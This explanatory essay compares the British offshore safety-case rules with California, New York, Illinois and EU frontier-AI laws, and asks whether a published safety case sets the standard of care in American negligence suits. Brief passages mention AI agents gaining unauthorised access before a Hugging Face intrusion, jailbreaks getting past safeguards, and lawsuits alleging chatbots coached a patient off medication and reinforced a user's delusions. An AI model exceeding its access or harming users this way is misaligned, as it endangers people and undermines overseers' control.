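The current British rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a new production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting work, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. In it, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and chosen suitable measures to control them, and that it manages its contractors satisfactorily.

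The duty to follow an accepted case covers the procedures in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. The 2015 regulations allow two defences to a prosecution for breaching this duty. The first applies in an emergency, if following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. The second applies if the operator took all reasonable precautions and the breach resulted from someone else's breach of a related duty.

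The operator also can't avoid a procedure by rewriting it. It must send any material revision to the regulator, normally three months ahead, and the revision takes effect only when the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also order a revision, giving its reasons, and can suspend the safety case if it does not accept the revised version. The platform may not operate during a suspension.

Suppose the accepted safety case for the pump says that a fitter needs a signed permit to remove the relief valve. If a supervisor lets the fitter remove it without one, the owner has broken the law even if the pipe holds. If the owner wants to replace the permit with a phone call, and the change is material, it has to persuade the regulator first.

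The AI laws share parts of this scheme. Each requires developers to put something in writing, and the American laws penalize developers that don't follow what they wrote. None requires a regulator to accept the developer's safety argument before a release.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

California's SB 53, published as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), is the simplest example. Its strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models exceed the computing threshold, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm reads SB 53 as covering developers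 anywhere in the world if Californians can use their models.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject, but it must then "implement" and "comply with" the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Davis Polk points out that this makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law, because a developer can be penalised for abandoning any practice it describes.

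Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a red team will spend 1,000 hours testing the safeguards before the release of any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Although no statute specifies that number, if the developer releases such a model after 600 hours, it has failed to comply with its own framework.

Before the release, the developer could instead lower the promise to 600 hours. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it could change the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. An oil platform's operator would have to wait for the regulator before making an equivalent change.

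The law also doesn't require a safety case. Before or at release, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer can comply by publishing this evidence without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

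The developer does not have to give any official the full assessment. It publishes the summaries, and may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from them if it describes what it removed and keeps the original for five years. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some dangers that a safety case would cover. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In Goemans and colleagues' template, a non-expert directs the attack, so it would probably fall outside the definition. A developer could then leave it out of its framework without breaking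 the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the act's text with one close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

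New York's law differs from California's in two ways that may matter. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, notes that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office will have the power to make rules. That office might be able to demand more specific promises, which California's attorney general cannot do.

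Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers the same developers as California's law and requires a framework on the same ten subjects, but developers don't have to write and follow one until 2028. From then on, large developers must also pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

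An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, apparently of an earlier version of SB 53, describes a similar requirement, with audits starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement.

The Illinois auditor must have access to experts on frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

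These rules would address some weaknesses in the reviews that companies arrange for themselves. But the auditor reports only on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, and on the quality of its internal controls. In the example above, the auditor would check that the red team worked for the promised 600 hours but, as under the White House Accord, would not have to ask whether that was enough. The audit is also annual, so a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone audits its release. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other.

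An offshore operator must also use an independent verifier and consider the verifier's reservations before it submits its safety case. The regulator then makes its own decision. Illinois will have independent verification but no such decision by a regulator.

### The European version comes closer to a safety case

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety requirements bind every company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, grants a waiver. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

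The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among those that accepted its Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined but is still bound by the duties, so it has to demonstrate compliance by some other adequate means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information.

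Signatories must decide beforehand how much systemic risk they will accept, judge whether each model stays within that level, and give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report that justifies going ahead. The American laws do not require this justification. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to meet the Code, commits it to updating a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it does not think an update is necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

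The Code is also more specific about testing. A signatory should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. They should have adequate access to the model, which may include a version with minimal safeguards. They should also have enough computing power and staff to test it.

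However, a developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to accept its report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles the offshore regulator's power to suspend a safety case, but the model will already be in use.

| | British offshore rules | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
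|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators and owners of offshore installations | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and deployed in the EU | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Written safety argument | A full safety case | For signatories, a justification for accepting the risk | None; a framework and summaries of assessments | None; as in California, plus an audit report |
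| Who receives the documents | The regulator | The AI Office | The public; a state office gets summaries on internal use | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| Approval before release or operation | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Departing from one's own document | An offence | Weakens the developer's proof that it complies with the Act | A violation | A violation from 2028 |
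| Main sanction | Prosecution; suspension of the safety case | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law would have entries much like California's in most of these rows, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template.

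The American penalties are small for companies of this size. The smallest developer that SB 53 treats as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation. In Europe, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would risk a fine of up to $300 million. California's total could be higher if one release involved many violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them, so a developer that skipped 400 hours of testing may have broken its framework once or several times.

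### The incentive to promise less

A law that penalizes companies for breaking their safety commitments, but does not require those commitments to be strong, encourages companies to keep them vague. Suppose one developer promises 1,000 hours of red-teaming and does 900, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does 50. The first has violated SB 53 and the second probably has not, although the first was far more careful. This gives company lawyers good reason to delete specific numbers from draft frameworks.

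Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vague language in frameworks that companies published before these laws applied, so the laws can't have caused all of it. In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it attributed the change to competition, not to fear of penalties.

The laws also give developers reasons to make firm promises. A developer must address all ten subjects, and if it weakens its framework, it has to explain why in public, where readers can compare the two versions. It may also want customers and employees to see firm promises. It is hard to tell whether these pressures outweigh the risk of a penalty, since hardly any framework has been through more than one annual review under the law.

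Under the offshore regime, the regulator handles the problem by judging the promise itself. An operator that promised "appropriate" valve tests could expect the regulator to ask how often and by what method it would test, and could not operate until the regulator accepted its answer.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In response to the laws, OpenAI keeps two documents. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It still uses the older Preparedness Framework, "including in situations where our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements".

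| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal duties in California and the EU | To set OpenAI's own approach to severe risks |
| Which models | Those that the laws cover | Does not depend on the laws' computing thresholds |
| Levels of danger | Tiers 1 to 3 | High and Critical |
| A model at the top level in cybersecurity | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Adequate safeguards during development as well as before release |

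The legal document is weaker in some respects but not all. It covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence an election, because the EU Code requires signatories to manage that risk. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. The document's top tier for cyberattacks uses nearly the same test as the Critical level that Astra reached.

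But many of its commitments are loose. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside experts' views, estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable", and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but doesn't define those levels numerically. An attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken such a promise unless the company's records showed that its staff considered the risk too high.

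There is a reasonable case for keeping the two documents separate. A company that tries out stricter rules than the law requires will sometimes fall short of them, and if every failure could lead to a penalty, it might stop publishing the rules. OpenAI can revise its Preparedness Framework as it learns, while the legal document sets minimum requirements that the company is confident it can meet. The drawback is that an outsider may read a firm promise in the Preparedness Framework and assume that the state can enforce it.

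The state might still try to hold OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description fairly well. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the governance framework together describe its practices, and the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. The state could argue that OpenAI cannot choose which of the two documents is binding. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one published framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

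The two documents also assign responsibility to different OpenAI companies. The subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk for European purposes. The EU therefore has a local company to hold responsible for models built mostly elsewhere.

### When a safety claim is false

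A developer can also break the law by misdescribing its safety work. SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Illinois's law uses the same wording. Both laws excuse a statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

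This rule is broader than the duty to follow a framework because it covers claims the developer makes anywhere, including in a blog post or a system card. It would cover statements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework even if that document is not the company's legal framework. If the developer in the example wrote that its red team had worked for 1,000 hours when the true figure was 600, the state would have a strong case. The state would find it much harder to disprove a statement that testing was "extensive". If the developer breaks a promise about the future, that does not by itself show that the promise was false when the developer made it.

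The ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in both states mention only large ones. The smaller developers remain subject to general consumer-protection law. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, which usually means misleading reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. That rule fits the case of a bank that bought an agent because the seller claimed it would always ask permission. It fits less well when the victims of a catastrophe never bought or used the model, so the state laws add something in those cases.

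### How would anyone find out?

California's attorney general, unlike an offshore regulator, has no inspectors and no copy of the safety case, so enforcement depends largely on people inside the companies. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report their employer to the attorney general or federal authorities, if they reasonably believe that it has created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. As Kodama and Chen explain, an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a violation, and departing from a published safety framework now counts as a violation.

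The internal reporting channel might have helped the OpenAI team that noticed agents getting unauthorised access before the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53 requires the company to share reports from this channel with its officers and directors at least every quarter. But a quarterly summary could easily have arrived too late, because the alert that exposed the intrusion came only 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

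Incident reports are the other source of information. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California and Illinois also require a warning within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The EU Code's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

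Some events that would invalidate a safety case, such as the theft of a model's weights, do not trigger these duties everywhere. Signatories to the EU Code must report such a theft within five days. In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

Regulators have had little time to enforce any of this. The Commission's powers date from August 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement in New York. The Illinois audits are more than a year away. California's law has applied since the beginning of 2026, but apparently no court has yet ruled on what it means to comply with a frontier AI framework.

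Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in California and Illinois, and the Illinois act expressly creates no private right of action. Both states leave existing legal duties and remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence, and a company's failure to follow its own framework might serve as evidence.

### Proposals that would let the government stop a release

In October 2026 Anthropic offered members of Congress a draft of a federal law. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This power would cover only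 dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

The figures match those in SB 53, but the power to block is new. That power would bring American law closer to the offshore regulations, which let the regulator prohibit operations if it considers the proposed measures insufficient. The burden of proof would still differ, because an offshore operator may not start until it has satisfied the regulator, whereas under Anthropic's draft, as reported, the government would have to find that a model was dangerous. The word "imminently" would make that finding difficult if the danger were a biological weapon that a novice might need a year to build. Another obstacle to the proposal is that the administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight.

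Under another federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed independent verification organizations would assess the "adequacy" of a very large developer's framework and governance. They could object that 600 hours of red-teaming was too little, even if the developer had promised only 600 and completed them. California's SB 813 also proposed outside bodies of this kind.

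## Can a published safety case set the standard of care in a negligence suit?

A published safety case can be strong evidence in a negligence suit, but under existing American law it does not by itself set the standard of care. A jury usually decides what a reasonable developer would have done, and it may find that the measures in the developer's safety case fell short of what the law requires or went beyond it.

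Suppose a developer writes in a published safety case that its red team will work for 1,000 hours. The team stops after 600, the developer releases the model, and a novice gets past the safeguards and uses the model to spread a pathogen. The victims' lawyers could use the safety case in several ways, each subject to limits that courts developed long before AI. Many of those limits appear in the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of state law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the Restatements but do not have to, and the law varies by state.

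### What other developers do

The plaintiff's lawyers might start by showing that other developers finish their tests. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, departing from custom is evidence of negligence and following it is evidence of care, but neither is conclusive. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to meet safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

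The best-known case on the limits of custom is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 a storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing along the American east coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters had not heard the forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner anyway, because a radio cost little and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting one.

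A developer therefore cannot defend 600 hours of testing as sufficient merely by showing that its rivals do 500. Hand also noted that one company had already fitted its tugs with radios. A plaintiff could similarly use a careful competitor's safety case to show that a safeguard was available. But Choi doubts that the law would expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. A method that appears in only one company's safety case might be too new to require of other developers.

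In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. They are right that a jury may hear about such a standard, but "force" is a little strong, since the jury may disregard it. Choi points out that the NIST framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had fallen short of it. It would be far easier to test whether a developer had kept a promise of 1,000 hours.

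### Breaking one's own rules

The 1,000 hours is a problematic standard of care because the developer chose the number. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual was evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and that the test of reasonable care does not depend on what the company believes. New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

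These decisions protect companies that set themselves ambitious rules. The victims would have to show that stopping at 600 hours was careless, regardless of what the developer had promised. A safety case could help them more than a shop manual would, because a safety case is supposed to give reasons. If the developer wrote that its risk estimate was unreliable with less than 1,000 hours of testing, the victims' lawyers could rely on that explanation as well as the broken promise.

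Some scholars would give a company's own specifications more weight. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which victims who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take their case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. One possible definition of a malfunction in the paper is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model.

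A published rulebook would then be very useful to victims. The doctrine is a better fit for a model defrauding a customer than for a jailbreak, because developers openly expect some jailbreaks to succeed. Ramakrishnan presents it as a proposal for courts to adopt, not as existing law.

### What the developer foresaw

A developer that has published a safety case on biological weapons can hardly claim that a biological attack was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings by AI companies and researchers to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable. Under the Third Restatement, courts deciding whether conduct was careless consider how foreseeable the harm was, how severe it could be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

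But foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a company careless. Carmakers, for example, know that people will die in their cars. Courts can also decide that a defendant owed the victims no duty, even if the harm was predictable. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their products.

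The safety case's scope also matters. An argument about biological weapons is weak evidence that the developer foresaw espionage by a state. But if the developer's own staff had warned about espionage and the safety case left it out, the omission might help the victims more than a thorough safety case would have.

### Promises that others relied on

People who take on a task for someone else's protection must carry it out with reasonable care. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, they can be liable to a third person if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over somebody else's duty to that person, or if the harm resulted from someone's reliance on them.

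The person who relied on the promise can be someone other than the victim. For example, the maker of a study app might remove its own filter because the model's developer has published a promise to run classifiers on every request. If the developer then quietly switches the classifiers off, someone injured as a result could point to the app maker's reliance. Without a connection like this, the argument is weak, since most victims of a catastrophe will never have read a safety case.

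Courts also read such undertakings narrowly. Dow Chemical had researched silicone's toxicity for its affiliate Dow Corning, which later sold breast implants. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that this research did not make Dow Chemical liable to women who said the implants had injured them. A developer that publishes a risk assessment has not necessarily undertaken to protect everyone the model might affect.

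### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

California's SB 53 could give the promise of 1,000 hours more weight. If the promise appears in the developer's framework, stopping at 600 hours breaks the law. Many courts treat an unexcused violation of a safety statute as negligence, under a doctrine called negligence per se. In California the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, and in Illinois it is strong but not conclusive evidence of negligence.

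The victims would have to show that the statute was meant to prevent this kind of harm to people like them. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so victims of an attack too small to meet its definition of one might fail to show this. The developer could also argue that SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and does not set a standard for testing. And the victims would still need to prove that the missing 400 hours made a difference.

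Obeying the statute is not a complete defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has specified otherwise. This partly offsets the incentive to promise less, because a jury can still find that 50 hours of "appropriate" testing was careless.

### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

Judge Hand wrote down a test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. A precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a safeguard that reduces a risk without removing it, the relevant probability is the reduction:

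B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

B is the yearly cost of the safeguard, P₀ and P₁ are the yearly chances of the harm without it and with it, and L is the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.04%. It is worth

(0.0010 − 0.0004) × $50 billion = $30 million a year

Leaving it out is careless if it costs $20 million a year, but not if it costs $60 million.

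The British goal of making risk "as low as is reasonably practicable" is stricter. Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), this has meant taking any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

| Yearly cost | American negligence test | British regulatory test |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Required | Required |
| $60 million | Not required | Required unless twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate |
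| $600 million | Not required | Probably not required |

There is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, although a regulator would probably require a higher ratio for a potential disaster than for a minor risk. If an AI developer copied the British test into its safety case and then left out the $60 million safeguard, it might violate its own safety case without being negligent in an American court. The Indiana and New York decisions address this situation.

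A safety case can supply the numbers for Hand's test. In the earlier worked example, expected deaths were 19 a year when safeguards tripled the time an attacker needed, and about 34 when they only doubled it. If a jury valued each life at $10 million, keeping the stronger safeguards would be worth about $150 million a year. If a developer let them deteriorate to save $40 million, a plaintiff could draw much of the argument for negligence from the developer's own safety case.

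The result depends on the estimates. If the developer's expert persuaded the jury that the safeguard in the first example would cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.06, the safeguard would be worth $15 million a year, and the developer would no longer have to adopt even the $20 million version. Juries seldom receive figures this precise.

The test also doesn't guarantee that a company will take the precautions it requires. A developer with only $10 billion to lose would save an expected $6 million a year by adopting that safeguard, so spending $20 million on it would make no financial sense, even though the law requires it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which a model does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. He concedes that this works only if near misses are common. If there were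 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, such damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but if there were only ten, they probably could not deter the most extreme risks.

### Does ordinary testing defeat a claim?

Weil doubts that victims would usually get as far as arguing about costs. He expects a developer that does the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluation to escape liability for a jailbreak, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold. Courts ask narrow questions about carelessness. When someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have stayed home. By the same logic, a court might not ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.

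*The T.J. Hooper* is an obvious but partial reply, because the tug owners could have bought a radio, while a developer cannot buy a cure for jailbreaks. For this reason Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, for which a company is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts hesitate to add activities to this category.

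Weil wrote before the release of GPT-5, and his argument has since weakened somewhat. OpenAI has limited the most dangerous abilities of GPT-6 Astra to selected users and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A lawyer can now cite limited access and delay as specific precautions a real developer has taken. The lawyer's task would be easier if the developer had promised in a safety case to restrict access after a serious failure and then hadn't done so. The victims would no longer need to argue that building the model was unreasonable.

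### When a criminal comes in between

In most misuse cases the developer will blame the criminal. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, that defense fails if the likelihood of the crime was one of the hazards that made the developer's conduct negligent. For example, someone who agreed to lock a warehouse but left it open cannot avoid liability by blaming the thief. A safeguard argument addresses this hazard, so a developer that published one would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

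The victims must still overcome some courts' reluctance to hold companies liable for other people's crimes. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns. Weil distinguishes the two because nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers can and do add safeguards against misuse. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate. However, nuclear liability has its own statutory scheme, so a court could not simply apply it to AI.

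OpenAI is contesting these points in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The California Supreme Court imposed a duty to protect an identifiable victim in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), but that case involved a therapist and a patient. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, although it may have a fuller record of what they said.

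A developer might also blame the model. California limits this defence with a statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, invoke the statute in their suit against OpenAI.

Even if the crime was foreseeable, the victims have to prove that it would probably have failed without the developer's carelessness. Statistics from a safety case could weaken their claim. If a developer let its safeguards weaken as in the worked example, its carelessness would account for 15 of the 34 expected deaths, or 44%, which is too low to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the developer had left the safeguards out altogether, its carelessness would account for 73 of 92 expected deaths,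 or 79%.

Courts have used similar arithmetic in drug cases. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Evidence about the specific case can be stronger than averages, and an AI company may have a transcript of what the attacker asked and what the model answered. But if a rival was offering an equally capable model with no safeguards, the developer could argue that the attacker would have used that one instead.

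### Suing over the product instead

Claimants often plead product liability alongside negligence because it lets them focus more on the model and less on its developer's conduct. The *Complaint* (2026) in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a stalking case, alleges strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and negligent entrustment (supplying something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously). The *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by Adam Raine's parents over his death, also combines product and negligence claims.

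Victims who never used the product can make such claims too. Fortune (2025) reports a suit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whom her son killed. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that reinforced his delusions about her.

California's design-defect rules could considerably change the role of a safety case. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A safety case places a similar burden of proof on the developer.

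It is unclear whether product liability law applies to AI models. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Choi wonders whether the "product" label suits a system that teams of people keep adjusting after its release. He adds that most product liability law now rests on reasonableness, so negligence and product liability claims may lead to similar results.

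Product liability would also miss some of the most serious risks. Ramakrishnan notes that it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover the theft of a model's weights, an accident with a model that a company uses internally, or many open-weight releases. The intrusion at Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Negligence can cover all of these. It also directly addresses procedures such as red-teaming and monitoring, which much of a safety case covers, while product liability focuses on the finished product.

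Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of the care its makers took. A safety case would be a natural guide to that architecture, though the jury would still need to know whether the safeguards were running when the harm occurred.

### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, he worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. If a developer pays for a study, learns that novices can get past its safeguards and releases the model anyway, the study may become the main exhibit at trial, a risk the developer could have avoided by never running it.

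The law reduces the incentive to stay ignorant a little, because failing to run a standard test can itself be negligent. But no jury would blame a company for omitting a test that nobody had thought of, so the incentive is strongest for new and poorly understood dangers, which society depends heavily on developers to find.

Rules of evidence add to the difficulty. Under the federal rules, claimants generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but a study done before the accident has no such protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to keep a company's routine safety reviews confidential, reasoning that companies have enough other reasons to conduct them. Claimants can also quote a developer's statements against it. If a developer offers its own safety case to prove the model was safe, claimants may object that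 the document is hearsay, and the developer would probably have to call the people who wrote it to testify.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, and cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said much the same. The nuclear industry has licences, inspectors and a cap on liability, so the finding may not carry over to AI. The two views are compatible, because a record that a company found a problem will probably help its defence if it fixed the problem and will hurt if it did nothing. Ramakrishnan fears that some companies will avoid looking for problems in case they end up with a record of one they didn't fix.

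He concludes that AI urgently needs regulation before release, with government or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. In an earlier article, he, van der Merwe and their colleagues also preferred regulation to lawsuits if they had to choose.

### What claimants have alleged so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a developer's safety case or framework sets the standard of care for catastrophic misuse. But claimants have begun to use companies' published policies and internal warnings against them. The claims described below are allegations unless a court ruling is mentioned.

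The clearest example of a lawsuit using a published policy concerns medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for tapering off her medication over about 25 days, and that she died soon after the last dose. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behavior. The Model Spec gives its guidance against regulated medical advice less authority than its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override.

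The family argues that OpenAI's rule was too weak and that the copyright rule shows it knew how to write a stronger one. This avoids the difficulty in the Wal-Mart case because the family uses the document as evidence of what was feasible, not as the legal standard. The same reasoning could apply to catastrophes. If a developer described strict identity checks for its cyber tools but not for equally dangerous biological ones, victims could ask why. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court when IBTimes UK reported on it, but said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

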